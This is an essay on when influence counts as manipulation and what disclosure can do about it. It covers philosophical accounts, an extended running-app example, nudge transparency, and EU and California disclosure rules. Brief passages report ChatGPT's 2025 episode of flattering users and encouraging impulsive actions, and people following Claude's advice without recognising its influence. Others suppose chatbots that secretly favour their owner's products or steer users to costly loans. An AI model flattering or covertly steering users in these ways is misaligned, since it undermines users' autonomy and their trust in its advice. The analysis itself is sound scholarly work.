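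Sunstein doubts that any single definition covers all manipulation, and offers eight related ones. The simplest describes manipulation as trickery that "does not respect its victim's capacity for reflective and deliberative choice". The one he prefers for law and policy excludes lies and deception, and replaces "trickery" with influence intended to affect thought or action, partly because someone can use guilt to manipulate people without tricking them. If manipulation is trickery, a disclosure that people understand should usually end it. Under the broader definition it may not, since an influencer can openly fail to respect someone's capacity to choose.

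The word "respect" seems to require a value judgment, just as "sufficiently" did in Sunstein's earlier definition in *Fifty Shades of Manipulation* (2015). His judgments about particular cases are more informative. He thinks that a default set by an official is not manipulative if she hides nothing and people can easily opt out. He is more critical of car rental companies that add expensive insurance by default, and wants them to provide both information and a one-click way to refuse, so disclosure is only half of his remedy. In *Manipulation-Free Nudging, 2* (2025), he writes that convincing objections are less likely when a nudge has legitimate aims, is fully transparent and is open to public scrutiny, but that some well-meant nudges are still manipulative.

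### Five cases before and after disclosure

The differences between the definitions are clearest when they are applied to the same cases. Suppose that subliminal images work as well as people imagine, which is very unlikely according to the Stanford Encyclopedia. In each case the target understands the disclosure, and giving in would go against her interests and her better judgment.

- **Subliminal image.** A cinema flashes pictures of cola too briefly for anyone to see. It tells the audience after the film.
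- **Announced subliminal image.** The cinema announces before the film that it will flash such pictures. The further disclosure is a small light that comes on with each flash.
- **Guilt trip.** Mike works on Janice, then admits that he is trying to make her feel guilty so that she will stay at home.
- **Disclosed default.** The licensing agency adds its notice to the donor form.
- **Flattery.** A salesman praises a customer's taste, and she then learns that he says this to everyone.

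Each cell gives the verdict on whether the influence is manipulation, before and then after the disclosure. Most of these verdicts come from applying a definition to a case that its author didn't discuss.

| Case | Hidden influence | Noggle (2025) and Barnhill | Gorin | Klenk | Sunstein |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subliminal image | yes → yes | yes → yes | yes → yes | yes → yes | yes → yes |
| Announced subliminal image | yes → no | yes → depends | yes → yes | yes → yes | yes → depends |
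| Guilt trip | no → no | yes → depends | depends → depends | yes → yes | probably → probably |
| Disclosed default | yes → no | yes → depends | yes → yes | yes → yes | no → no |
| Flattery | yes → no | yes → depends | yes → yes | yes → yes | yes → depends |

"Depends" in the Noggle and Barnhill column means that the answer depends on whether the target's response is still faulty once she knows about the influence. A customer who has learned that the salesman flatters everyone may still enjoy the flattery and buy the coat. Experiments are needed to find out whether people do respond like this, so on these two accounts nobody can tell from the wording of a disclosure whether it has ended the manipulation.

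The cinema's announcement leaves the influence hidden because viewers still can't tell when it is happening. With the light, they know about each flash as it comes, so on the hidden-influence account the manipulation probably stops. That is hard to accept if the craving comes anyway, because the audience would then be in Zaire's position, fully informed but no better able to resist.

The guilt trip is the least certain row. Sunstein discusses a girl who cries because her mother won't come to her school play. If the tears are sincere, he thinks, she may be informing her mother of something that ought to affect the decision. Mike's fear, if it is real, is also a reason for Janice to stay at home, though perhaps a weak one, and she learns of it from his complaints, so Gorin's verdict depends on the details. Klenk says the case clearly counts as manipulation on his definition, but that is true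 only if Mike chose his words for the guilt they would cause, whether or not Janice learned anything worth knowing from them. His admission would settle that point but would not make his conduct any better.

### Disclosures that manipulate

An influencer can also use the disclosure itself to manipulate people, for example by overloading them with information, as Goodin described. Sunstein counts deliberately confusing people with complexity as manipulation.

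Hao Wang argues that even a clear notice can be manipulative. His example is the FICO credit score, which more than 90 per cent of American lenders use. Information about what goes into the score is public, so borrowers learn that it rewards paying bills on time. According to Wang, they gradually come to see such rules as natural and the score as scientific and neutral, and they stop asking whether it is arbitrary or unfair. Lenders benefit because they can charge these well-disciplined borrowers higher interest at less risk of default. Wang concludes that the disclosure exploits people's vulnerabilities to benefit those with more power.

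Klenk agrees that transparency can be manipulative, but he rejects this explanation. He argues that people follow norms everywhere, and if that is a vulnerability, it is unclear why kindness isn't one too. Accepting norms without thinking also has drawbacks whether or not a powerful company profits from it. If the score is unfair, it was unfair before anyone published the criteria. Klenk thinks publishing the criteria at worst fails to free people from the system, which is different from harming them, and that keeping the criteria secret would hardly be better.

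The distinction between harming people and failing to free them is the weakest part of this reply. If publication stops people complaining, an unfair system may last longer, leaving the borrowers under it worse off. But Klenk is right that nobody has shown that this happens. He also agrees with another of Wang's critics that following the rules can be in borrowers' interest.

Klenk instead asks why an organisation chose a particular way of being transparent. An organisation that explains its algorithm in a video because people learn well from videos isn't manipulating anyone. It is manipulative to choose video to win favour with users, even if the video is identical. Other suspect motives include satisfying a regulator and using whatever feature came with the software. An accurate, readable notice that a company prints only because the law requires it could therefore be manipulative, while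 a sincere but confusing one would not be.

That may be a fair judgment of the two companies, but it is a strange judgment of their notices, since the first would serve the reader better. Inspectors also cannot observe motives directly. As a partial solution, Klenk suggests looking at the available means and checking whether the influencer chose one that revealed more or less. He thinks this could extend to organisations and machines, which may not have intentions but do have functions. If a company tested ten versions of a notice and published the one that readers understood least, an inspector could judge that choice from the test results without knowing what anyone at the company was thinking.

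## The test of whether you would endorse the influence if you knew

Suppose you are trying to eat less, and a friend secretly moves the crisps to the far end of the table. On the hidden-influence account, and probably on Klenk's indifference view too, she has manipulated you, if only trivially. But most people would thank her if they found out.

The endorsement test builds on this reaction. An influence is acceptable if the target would approve of it on learning the facts, and unacceptable otherwise. The friend passes, but the man who kept offering drinks to a recovering alcoholic fails, even though he concealed nothing, because she would hardly approve of it. So the test allows hidden influence that people would welcome and rules out open influence that they don't want.

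The test also allows for differences between people. Someone who isn't on a diet might find it impertinent of a friend to move the crisps, and the act would then fail the test, though it passes for a dieter. It is hard to account for such differences with a theory that sorts influences by method.

### Where the test comes from

Philosophers developed the idea while working on a slightly different question: when are a person's desires really her own? In *Constructing the Inner Citadel*, Christman asks whether people act freely if the desires behind their actions lack "the pedigree of authenticity". Harry Frankfurt and Gerald Dworkin had answered in the 1970s by pointing out that people have desires about their desires. A smoker may want a cigarette and also wish she didn't want it. On their view, her craving is less her own than a desire she is glad to have, or "identifies with".

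This answer has a gap, because a hypnotist who can make someone want cigarettes can presumably also make her glad to want them. Dworkin therefore added a condition that he called procedural independence. A person's approval of her own desire counts only if nobody produced the approval by manipulation, deception or other means that undermine her ability to reflect. Dworkin recognised that this condition requires a way to distinguish influences that subvert reflection from those that improve it, as a good education does, but he left open how to make that distinction.

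John Christman looked at how desires arise. Quante (2012), in *Autonomous by default*, calls this historical component a crucial advance on the theories of Frankfurt and Dworkin. In 1991 Christman asked whether the person resisted the development of the desire, or would have resisted if she had paid attention to it at the time. His later condition is that she would not feel alienated from the desire if she reflected on how she came to have it. To be alienated from a desire, she has to experience it as something foreign that she wants to disown, and merely failing to be proud of it is not enough. Both versions require that nothing distorts her reflection.

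Quante criticises Christman for replacing identification with non-alienation. Non-alienation is easier to achieve. A man who learns that an advertising campaign gave him his taste for a brand of coffee may not care. He isn't alienated from the taste, but he doesn't endorse the campaign either. The endorsement test requires approval, so it is stricter than Christman's condition.

The two also differ in that Christman's condition concerns whether a desire is the person's own, while the endorsement test concerns whether somebody acted acceptably in influencing her. A boy whose classmates taunt him for being weak may take up weightlifting and come to love it. Twenty years later he may be entirely at peace with his desire to lift weights and still not approve of the taunts.

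*Freedom, Desire, and Necessity* (2023) classes theories like Dworkin's and Frankfurt's as subjectivist and theories like Joseph Raz's as objectivist. In subjectivist theories, a person's autonomy depends on their own attitudes, regardless of what they desire. The endorsement test is also subjectivist. A friend who lures you into a pointless hobby passes the test if you approve of both the hobby and the luring.

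### Four choices that the test leaves open

A more exact statement of the test has several blanks in it:

*An influence is acceptable if and only if the target at time t, on learning facts F about the influence, approves of X.*

Whoever applies the test has to decide whether *t* is before or after the influence, which facts *F* includes, and whether *X* is the outcome or the method. They also have to decide whether "approves" means that the target has said she approves or that somebody predicts she would. These choices can change the verdict.

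An app might gradually make a reluctant user love running. Ruth installs one in January because her doctor wants her to exercise more. She plans to walk, because running has taken over her brother's life and she doesn't want to take it up. The company that makes the app prefers her to run, because runners renew their subscriptions more often than walkers. The app adds thirty seconds of jogging to her walks, then a minute, and always stops before she is out of breath. It plays her favourite songs only while she jogs. For the first three months it also reports her pace as 5 per cent faster than it is, so that she believes she has a talent for running. By December she loves running, gets up at six to do it, and spends most weekends with a running club.

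The test can give different answers before and after the influence. Ruth would have been appalled in January if someone had described this future to her, but in December she is delighted with it. She has an advantage as a judge at each point. In January she can still refuse, and the app hasn't yet changed what she cares about. By December she knows what it is like to enjoy a run, which she could only guess at before.

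**Actual or predicted approval.** Suppose the company tells a thousand former users everything, including the false pace, and nine in ten say they don't mind. Without asking Ruth, it reasonably predicts that she won't mind either, but when she finds out in December she is furious about the false pace. If only actual approval counts, the company has failed the test. But that rule would also condemn the friend with the crisps until you found out and thanked her. Anyone who wants to use the test before acting has to ask or predict, and an influencer who predicts usually stands to gain from predicting approval.

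The result of the test depends on which facts Ruth knows. The company could give her a short account saying that the app uses gentle sessions and music to make exercise more pleasant. She would not object to that in January or in December. A full account would add the false pace, the money the company makes from runners, and how far the change in her would go. A sensible rule is to include every fact that would change her verdict. The short account fails this rule, but applying the rule requires knowing which facts matter to Ruth, and she may not know that until she hears them.

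The target may not even know that an influence took place. Wright (2026), in *Expert Judgement Can Be Easily Hacked by AI, Anthropic Study Finds*, reports that 86 per cent of participants in a study by the AI company Anthropic followed the advice of its model Claude, while only a small fraction acknowledged that it had played a role in their decisions. People who don't believe they were influenced can't easily say whether they approve of the influence.

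**Outcome or method.** By December, Ruth knows the full account, including that her love of running began partly because the app showed her a false pace. She wouldn't give up running for anything, but she still thinks the company had no business lying to her. The app passes if the test is whether she endorses the outcome, and fails if it is whether she endorses the method. Whether she keeps running doesn't settle this, since people can keep a choice while resenting how they came to make it. Philosophers of autonomy have tended to look at how a desire came about, and according to *Autonomy and History* (2014), many of them think a desire can be autonomous only if it came about in the right way.

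The table gives Ruth's actual answers.

| Judge | What she learns | Approves of the outcome? | Approves of the method? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth in January | short account | yes | yes |
| Ruth in January | full account | no | no |
| Ruth in December | short account | yes | yes |
| Ruth in December | full account | yes | no, though the company predicted yes |

The app is the same in every row, but it passes the test in five of the eight cells, or six if the company's prediction counts. A company that could choose its own version of the test could easily pick one that its app would pass.

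The rule about facts suggests setting aside the short account, which removes four of the passes. The two Ruths then agree that the company shouldn't have lied about her pace. If the company had used only the short runs and the music, without the lie, both Ruths might accept the method but would still disagree about the outcome. More facts wouldn't settle this disagreement, because it comes from their different values.

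### The influencer's version of the test

An influencer can seldom ask the target whether she would endorse the influence, so in practice influencers often ask themselves whether they would be comfortable telling her what they are doing. Anthropic included a version of this question in *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), published on January 21, 2026, which describes how the company wants Claude to behave and is also used to train the model. In a passage on preserving people's ability to think for themselves, Askell and colleagues offer the heuristic that it is "a red flag for manipulation" if Claude is trying to influence someone "in ways that Claude wouldn't feel comfortable sharing", or in ways it "expects the person to be upset about if they learned about it".

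These two checks can give different results. A shameless salesman would be comfortable describing his tactics to a customer who would be very upset to hear about them. Someone planning a surprise party isn't comfortable sharing the plan, though the guest of honour will probably be pleased. Only the second check concerns the target's reaction, so it is closer to the endorsement test. It relies on predicting that reaction, and the word "ways" suggests that it concerns the method. It doesn't specify which facts the person would learn, or whether she would learn them before or after the influence had worked.

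Like Thaler and Sunstein's publicity principle, the heuristic requires Claude only to consider how a disclosure would go, not to make one. It is also weaker than the endorsement test, because Claude's discomfort or the person's expected upset counts as a warning, but the absence of both doesn't prove that an influence is acceptable. This seems wise. Askell and colleagues admit that the line between manipulation and respectful influence can be ethically complicated, and they leave it to the model's judgment. Manipulating users is not among the seven things that the constitution forbids absolutely. Much therefore depends on training, and they acknowledge that training doesn't always produce the behaviour they intend. If it had left a model comfortable with flattery, checking for discomfort wouldn't alert the model when it flattered someone.

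OpenAI addresses a related problem in its Model Spec, the public description of how it wants its models to behave, whose current version it announced on October 29, 2026, in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a passage that tells the model to consider how a user might respond to relevant information, overlooked consequences or a chance to think more carefully. For instance, the model can point out to a user who wants to send an angry email that they might regret it later. But it should not "treat its prediction of what the user might eventually decide" as a decision already made.

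That passage takes a clear position on one of the four choices. It treats a prediction that the user would approve as a reason to raise the matter with her, but not as a replacement for her answer. An app that followed this rule could tell Ruth it suspected she would be happier as a runner, but it couldn't treat her expected gratitude as permission to start converting her. The rule is stricter than Anthropic's heuristic about the use of predictions, although it concerns how to interpret what a user wants and doesn't define manipulation.

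An earlier version of the document, OpenAI's *Model Spec* (October 27, 2025), also states more generally that the company will not allow anyone to use its models for manipulation at scale or for "undermining human autonomy". Mowshowitz reports that the 2026 update left these "red line" principles unchanged. They forbid manipulation without giving the model a way to recognise it. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), under the new version models should also be truthful about what they do. A model that obeyed would have to answer honestly if Ruth asked whether it was trying to turn her into a runner, but she would first need to suspect it.

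Anthropic's second check is whether people would be upset to learn of an influence, so it may miss an influence that changes what upsets them. The endorsement test has the same weakness.

### Whether a judge can approve of what formed her

The main objection to the endorsement test is that people's approval of an influence can't show it was acceptable if the influence shaped the standards they judge it by. When Ruth looks back in December, she judges the app by how much she enjoys running, and the app gave her that enjoyment. Similarly, a cult member may be sincerely grateful that he was recruited, but he would probably feel that way whether the cult had helped or harmed him.

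We can treat approval as evidence that an influence was good. Suppose that 95 in 100 people approve after an influence that was good for them, and 90 in 100 approve after one that was bad for them, because both kinds change what people care about. If you began by thinking the two equally likely, someone's approval should raise your confidence that the influence was good from 50 per cent to only about 51. But moving the crisps doesn't change your values, so if your friend had misjudged you, you would almost certainly say so. If only 10 in 100 people approve of this kind of influence when it is bad for them, approval should raise your confidence to about 90 per cent. These numbers are invented, but they show why the test works well for small favours and badly for conversions.

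A defender of the test could say that a person's approval is what makes an influence good or bad, rather than evidence that it is. The test would then favour influence that changes people more thoroughly. An app that left Ruth with some resentment would fail, but it would pass if it also removed the resentment. An influencer who knew this could set out to make people approve of how they had been influenced.

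The objection shows that later approval can be weak evidence that an influence was acceptable, but it doesn't show that the influence was wrong. Teachers, parents and friends also shape the people who later judge them. A pupil who learns to love poetry at school will look back on the lessons as a lover of poetry, but that doesn't mean the teacher needs some other justification. If people could not judge any influence that had changed them, nobody could endorse their own upbringing. Defenders of the test have suggested ways to make later approval stronger evidence, but each has a drawback.

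#### Asking the earlier self

One repair is to rely on Ruth's verdict in January, before she had used the app, because the app could not have influenced it. Christman's 1991 condition is similar, since it depends on whether the person would have resisted while the desire was developing. But in January Ruth had never enjoyed a run. Giving people's earlier selves a veto would rule out many unplanned changes that they are right to be glad of, whether or not an app caused them.

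*Freedom, Desire, and Necessity* gives another reason to doubt the test. It argues that people do something autonomously only if they do it for its own sake, and not solely as a means to something else. Ruth would have failed this condition if she had made herself run in January just to satisfy her doctor, but she meets it in December. The condition is necessary but not sufficient, so the app may still have manipulated her. Still, on this view, the earlier Ruth could have vetoed the change that made it possible for her to run autonomously.

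The earlier self has been influenced too. Ruth may hate running because a games teacher used to make the slowest children do an extra lap in the rain. If so, it isn't obvious why an attitude she got from the teacher should decide whether the app's influence on her was acceptable.

Gradual influence causes another difficulty, because there are many earlier selves. Suppose the app asks permission every Sunday for one small change in the coming week. Ruth agrees each time, because she likes running slightly more than she did the Sunday before. After fifty Sundays she has become someone the January Ruth would have refused to become, even though an earlier self approved every step. To prevent this, the app would have to describe the whole change at the start, but some apps learn as they go, and their makers may not know in advance where the changes will lead.

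#### Requiring reflection free of the influence

Another solution, suggested by Dworkin's idea of procedural independence, is to count approval only when the influence has not corrupted it. This would exclude the cult member's approval but might still count that of the pupil who loves poetry. But applying the test then requires knowing which influences corrupt reflection. If the answer is "the manipulative ones", the test can no longer help anyone identify manipulation. It needs an independent account of good reflection, and that account would largely determine which influences pass the test.

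It is also hard to imagine what Ruth would think without the app's influence. If we subtract her love of running, we are back to the January Ruth and all the problems of asking her. A practical approximation is to switch the app off for a month and then have someone with no stake in the answer ask her. This would show whether she is only responding to the songs and the praise. It would detect a weak influence better than a deep one, because a lasting love of running would remain after the app was off.

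In *Autonomy, Self Knowledge, and Liberal Legitimacy*, Christman acknowledges that making self-reflection central to autonomy appears to assume more self-knowledge than most people can achieve, and that reflection can disturb people's moral commitments. If Ruth spent a month examining why she runs, she might lose some of her pleasure in it, and it would be hard to say whether she had recognized the app's influence or just talked herself out of something good.

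#### Requiring approval of the method

The last repair is to ask Ruth what she thinks of the app's methods and disregard how pleased she is with the result. Her case gives this some support, because the app changed how she feels about running but didn't stop her from objecting to the false pace. People can often judge a method separately from its result, as the weightlifter does when he thinks about his classmates.

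They can't always do so. Some of the nine in ten former users who forgave the false pace may have forgiven it because they now love running, and it would be hard to tell which ones. Methods are also hard to judge apart from their purpose. Short, pleasant sessions with music could get Ruth to enjoy a betting app just as well. She would have to approve of the method as a way of bringing about this particular change, which again depends on her opinion of the outcome.

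Under this repair, some influences that people are glad of overall also count as unacceptable. Suppose a family lies to get a sick man to hospital. He is grateful to be alive but still thinks they shouldn't have lied to him. If the test requires him to approve of the method, the family acted unacceptably, although many people would say that they did the right thing and owe him an apology.

Ruth's app could ask her in January, and again in December, whether she approves of its methods and the full extent of the change. If she approved both times, it would be hard to object on her behalf. If her answers differed, the test would need a further principle for deciding which answer should count. Answers are most likely to differ when an influence changes what people want.

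## Disclosure for public scrutiny, and what the law now requires

Ruth's opinion of her running app was hard to rely on because the app had changed her. A journalist who had never used it wouldn't have this problem. She could discover that it exaggerated everyone's pace, publish this, and leave the company to explain itself. Some writers think the main use of disclosure is to let citizens, journalists and inspectors contest an influence, even if the people it steers never read a notice.

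On this view, the target needs to do little. An applicant for a driver's licence doesn't have to work out at the counter how defaults affect her if someone else has examined the form and can make the agency change it. The view also justifies openness on grounds other than helping people resist. De Marco and Douglas argue that a nudge can be easy to resist without being transparent. If they are right, transparency needs another justification, and democratic control is the obvious candidate. Schmidt responds to critics who fear that nudges are more insidious than taxes and mandates, and therefore harder for citizens to control.

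### The publicity principle

Thaler and Sunstein adapted their publicity principle from the philosopher John Rawls. It holds that a government should choose only policies it could and would defend in public. They want officials to be "happy to reveal both their methods and their motives", in a passage that Ivanković and Engelen quote. An official can apply the principle on her own. Suppose she is writing to late taxpayers and considers telling them that 90 per cent of their neighbours have paid. She could defend the letter at a press conference if the figure is true, but not if she made it up, in which case she should leave it out.

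An obvious weakness of the principle is that the influencer judges her own case. It stops an official who would be ashamed of her methods, but not one who sincerely believes that people need tricking for their own good and would gladly say so. Ivanković and Engelen cite the philosopher T. M. Wilkinson, who doubts that even publicity and transparency together would remove a government's motive and opportunity to manipulate. They also complain that Thaler and Sunstein never explain what kind of transparency they want or which nudges have it.

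The principle still has some force, because an official who expects journalists to obtain her files has good reason to take the imagined press conference seriously. If the government never had to publish anything, the principle would depend only on officials' good character.

### Announcing a type of influence and revealing each instance

Bovens arrived at his distinction by asking why Thaler and Sunstein accept the cafeteria but reject subliminal images. He imagines a government that tries to reduce obesity by splicing pictures of people happily eating carrots into a television programme, too briefly for anyone to see. Thaler and Sunstein object that this isn't transparent. They still object if the government announces that it will use subliminal images to combat social problems, because the images are invisible and so "impossible to monitor". But a government could announce its nudges in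 the same way, so an announcement can't be what makes the cafeteria acceptable. Bovens thinks the difference is that customers can see where the salad is, but viewers can't notice the images.

He calls the general announcement type transparency and openness about each particular use token transparency. Type transparency takes one statement from the government, but full token transparency would require a notice at every counter. As a compromise, he proposes that a watchful person should be able to spot a nudge and the intention behind it unaided. This requires no notices, but it limits which nudges a government may use. It also allows that person to "blow the whistle" if officials exceed their mandate.

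Experts with the right equipment could presumably find the carrots by going through the programme frame by frame. Bovens accepts this but thinks that citizens must be able to unmask manipulation themselves. Permission to use subliminal images would let a government use them for any purpose, and it might splice in adverts for its own re-election. He also thinks that even if a majority voted for a government that nudges, those who voted against it should be able to spot its nudges and avoid them.

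The compromise works better for the arrangement of the food than for the reasons behind it. A watchful customer can see that the salad is at eye level, but not whether the manager put it there for customers' health or because salad is more profitable. Since Bovens's condition includes the intention, many ordinary nudges would fail it unless people could also find out who arranged things and why. Schmidt's version, as reported by Ivanković and Engelen, requires only that a watchful person could detect the nudge and understand its aim with "not unreasonable effort", which might include looking something up.

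### What watchfulness requires

Neither Bovens nor Schmidt explains in detail who the watchful person is. Ivanković and Engelen define watchfulness as people's capacity to detect influences that undermine their own aims, with the support of resources they can consult.

One option is to allow only nudges that are obvious to an average person with no training. Ivanković and Engelen think this is too strict on governments, because it would rule out useful nudges such as the cafeteria's. Another is to train everybody to an expert level. That would be a great burden and might not work, because in research they cite, people who thought carefully were still susceptible to framing (for example, whether a surgeon describes an operation by its survival rate or its death rate). It would also use up attention that people need for more important decisions. A third option is to have a few experts watch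 for nudges, but then everyone else would depend on how well those experts communicated, and a government could still use more nudges than people could follow.

Ivanković and Engelen defend a version that allows people to be inattentive most of the time, as long as they can become attentive when they care about something. This requires citizens to have a basic education in how heuristics and the arrangement of options affect choices. The government has to publish a registry of its nudges, much as it publishes its statutes online. The public has to debate the aims of nudges and be able to veto them. Enough experts also have to keep watch in their own fields and warn others, especially about techniques like framing that laypeople struggle to detect. Ivanković and Engelen don't defend any nudge that people still can't resist with these safeguards in place.

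They exempt some nudges from transparency when more than autonomy is at stake. A government may paint fake potholes before a dangerous bend without telling drivers, because the potholes save lives. The exemption seems right in this case, but governments usually think their aims are important, so somebody else would have to decide when it applies.

The registry is the most practical of these proposals. An applicant who felt uneasy about the licence form could look up the donor default and read why the agency chose it. Ivanković and Engelen acknowledge that a registry suits influences that stay the same, since it has to describe techniques precisely and the techniques must have "fairly stable manifestations in public life".

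### Conversations that nobody else sees

Every customer in a cafeteria passes the same counter, so one watchful customer can complain on behalf of the rest. The argument for public scrutiny relies on this kind of shared view, but a chatbot writes a new message for each user, and normally nobody else reads it. Even if two users compare their messages, they can't easily tell whether the differences reflect their different questions or an attempt to influence them differently.

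Some influences are also invisible in any single conversation. Suppose a shopping assistant recommends its owner's brand to 60 per cent of users, when an impartial assistant would recommend it to 50 per cent. Each recommendation looks reasonable to the user who gets it. But an inspector with the logs of 1,000 conversations would find about 600 such recommendations, when she would expect about 500 from an impartial assistant. Chance would rarely move the total by more than about 30, so she could be confident that something was wrong. She would, however, need to know how often an impartial assistant would recommend the brand, and the company may dispute that.

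Users sometimes discover an influence themselves. In April 2025, ChatGPT began flattering people extravagantly and encouraging impulsive actions. *On Optimism for Interpretability*, a blog post by Goodfire, a company that develops tools for inspecting AI models, notes that OpenAI's tests before release missed the problem and that it was discovered only through users' reports. But this influence was crude and affected a great many people in much the same way. Users would have been much less likely to notice a system that flattered only those who responded well to it.

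Outsiders can still examine what the conversations have in common, such as the instructions a company gives its chatbot, the results it trained the chatbot to produce, and statistics from the logs. This is mostly what Bovens calls type transparency, which he rejected as insufficient for subliminal images. Chatbot users are somewhat better off than the television viewers in his example because they can read the words, but they can't see which arguments the system would have given somebody else.

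Publishing the conversations would expose the users. Companies can share a selection with researchers, and the page of Anthropic's Societal Impacts research team links to a dataset for independent research on how people use Claude. But a company that chooses the data also limits which questions researchers can answer. For private conversations, scrutiny probably has to come from a few inspectors with special access. Ivanković and Engelen considered that arrangement inadequate for nudges, but it is hard to think of a better one here.

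### What the EU's AI Act makes companies reveal

The transparency obligations in Article 50 of the EU's AI Act have applied since 2 August 2026. The EU put penalties for high-risk AI systems on hold but did not delay these obligations (Fadilpašić, 2026, *Celebrating the AI Act delay?*). The European Commission explains how it interprets them in its *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026). The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

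The duty most relevant to conversations falls on providers, the organisations that develop an AI system, or have it developed, and offer it under their own name. They must design the system so that people know they are interacting with an AI. The duty doesn't apply if this would be obvious to a reasonably well-informed, observant and careful person, or if the law authorises the system for fighting crime. The Commission reads the first exception as covering only cases with "almost no doubt left". A coding assistant that only professional developers can use would qualify, but a lifelike robotic pet wouldn't.

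The Commission also tries to make sure that people notice the disclosure. Providers must give the information clearly, no later than the start of the interaction. A line in the terms and conditions isn't enough, and neither is calling the chatbot an "assistant" or announcing that "Services on this website use AI". One prominent notice is usually sufficient, but the Commission expects reminders where people may grow attached to a system or be easily misled, as with AI companions and financial advice. The system must also disclose what it is when someone asks. In its guidelines, the Commission warns against notices so frequent that people stop seeing them.

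Under the guidelines, AI agents, which carry out tasks such as making bookings or negotiating contracts, should disclose whom they act for as well as that they are AI. This is a form of sponsor disclosure, and would be useful to someone negotiating the price of a car, for example. The Article itself mentions only disclosure that the person is dealing with an AI.

Article 50 contains three further duties. Providers must put machine-readable marks on AI-generated images, audio, video and text. Deployers, the organisations that use a system professionally, must tell people when they are subject to emotion recognition or biometric categorisation. Deployers must also label deepfakes, and label AI-generated text on matters of public interest unless a human has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility. The machine-readable marks come closest to serving public scrutiny, because the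 Commission lists researchers, journalists, civil society groups and public authorities among those who benefit from them. But the marks show only that a machine made the content, so they don't help journalists find out why it was made.

None of these duties requires a company to reveal its purpose. A chatbot could begin by saying that it is an AI, steer every user towards an expensive loan, and still comply with Article 50. The Commission lists manipulation at scale among the risks that the Article should reduce. That seems optimistic, particularly since *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026) found that labelling a chatbot as an AI made practically no difference to how far it shifted people's opinions.

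The Act defines emotion recognition as inferring emotions from biometric data, such as faces and voices. The duty to disclose it would therefore not have helped the teenager who saw adverts timed to her low mood if software had worked out from her written posts that she felt worthless.

According to the European Commission's introduction to its *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of certain AI systems*, enforcement falls mainly to national market surveillance authorities and, for the systems it supervises, the EU's AI Office. They can check fairly easily whether a label is there.

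### Whether openness excuses a technique

Since February 2025, Article 5(1)(a) of the AI Act has banned AI systems that use subliminal techniques, or purposefully manipulative or deceptive ones, with the aim or effect of materially distorting people's behaviour. The technique must appreciably impair people's ability to make an informed decision, lead them to a decision they wouldn't otherwise have made, and cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to.

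A company can't escape the ban just by being open. According to the Act's recitals, which explain its purpose, manipulative techniques include some that people are aware of but still can't control or resist. This is close to the view of Klenk and others that manipulation can be done in the open. Citing another recital, the European Commission states that complying with Article 50 doesn't imply that a system or its use is lawful, and that Article 5 may prohibit a system that is subject to Article 50.

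Disclosure can still affect whether the ban applies, although it isn't decisive. If people understand what a system is doing and can easily refuse, it is harder to show that the system impaired their decision. The Commission's separate guidelines on prohibited practices treat transparency as one mark of lawful persuasion.

The requirement of significant harm leaves a wide gap between the two Articles. Article 50 covers nearly every chatbot but deals only with identity. Article 5 addresses techniques and their effects, though only in serious cases. Probably neither would stop a chatbot from nagging users into keeping a cheap subscription. Other laws fill part of the gap. The Commission notes that EU consumer law already forbids misleading claims and omissions about a product's main characteristics, and that the Digital Services Act requires online platforms to explain the main parameters by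 which they rank content. Neither law does much to help someone whose political opinions a chatbot is trying to change.

### Political adverts and companion chatbots

Regulation (EU) 2024/900, most of which has applied since October 2025, goes further for political advertising. As Rauchfleisch and Jungherr summarise it, political adverts must carry a label and name their sponsor. If an advertiser uses personal data to choose who sees an advert, recipients must also be told the main parameters and logic behind that choice. A voter targeted in the way Cambridge Analytica targeted people would therefore learn something about why she was seeing the advert.

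The regulation also helps people who never received an advert. It provides for a public European repository of online political adverts, where a journalist can read what a campaign told other voters. Adverts suit a repository because each is a fixed text that many people see. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr note that the regulation doesn't govern AI chatbots, although they think its approach is a better model for them than labels about origin. A repository of chatbot conversations would be far harder to build because of the privacy and variety problems already described. Google and Meta stopped carrying political adverts in the EU before the rules took effect, so for many voters the regulation has removed adverts instead of explaining them.

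California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, covers companion chatbots, which offer humanlike conversation to meet people's social needs. An operator must disclose that the chatbot is artificial if a reasonable person might otherwise take it for a human. If the operator knows that a user is a minor, it must also remind them at least every three hours that the chatbot isn't human and suggest taking a break. Operators must publish a protocol for handling suicidal users and, from July 2027, report each year to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention on how often they referred users to crisis services. People injured by a violation can sue.

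Operators profit when people keep using their companions, and the reminder to take a break addresses this only indirectly. An earlier draft of the law would have restricted rewards at unpredictable intervals, a technique for keeping users engaged, but legislators removed that provision. The law also doesn't require operators to tell users that they designed or trained a companion to prolong conversations.

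| Rule | What it reveals | To whom | By whom |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, chatbots and agents | that it is an AI; for agents, also whom they act for (per the guidelines) | the person in the conversation | provider |
| AI Act, generated content | that a machine made it | anyone with a detection tool | provider |
| AI Act, emotion recognition and biometric categorisation | that the system is operating | people subject to it | deployer |
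| AI Act, deepfakes and public-interest text | that AI generated or altered it | the audience | deployer |
| Digital Services Act | main parameters for ranking content | the platform's users | online platform |
| Regulation 2024/900 | that it is a political advert, the sponsor, and the logic of any targeting | recipients, and the public through the repository | publisher and sponsor |
| SB 243, notices | that the chatbot is artificial; for known minors, regular reminders | the user | operator |
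| SB 243, reports | number of crisis referrals and protocols | a state office | operator |

Article 5(1)(a) isn't in the table because it doesn't require anyone to disclose anything. The rule on political adverts is the only disclosure rule that comes close to making an influencer explain its aim, since the word "political" and the sponsor's name usually make that aim clear.

### Checking whether a stated purpose is true

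If a legislature did require chatbots to disclose their purpose, an inspector would find that claim much harder to test than a claim about identity, which can be tested by finding out whether a person or a machine wrote the messages. A company that earns a commission on every loan could state that its assistant exists to help people make informed financial decisions, and some of its staff might believe this. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr observe that a purpose disclosure can mislead because it depends on what the deployer reports. They conclude that such disclosures should be binding and open to audit.

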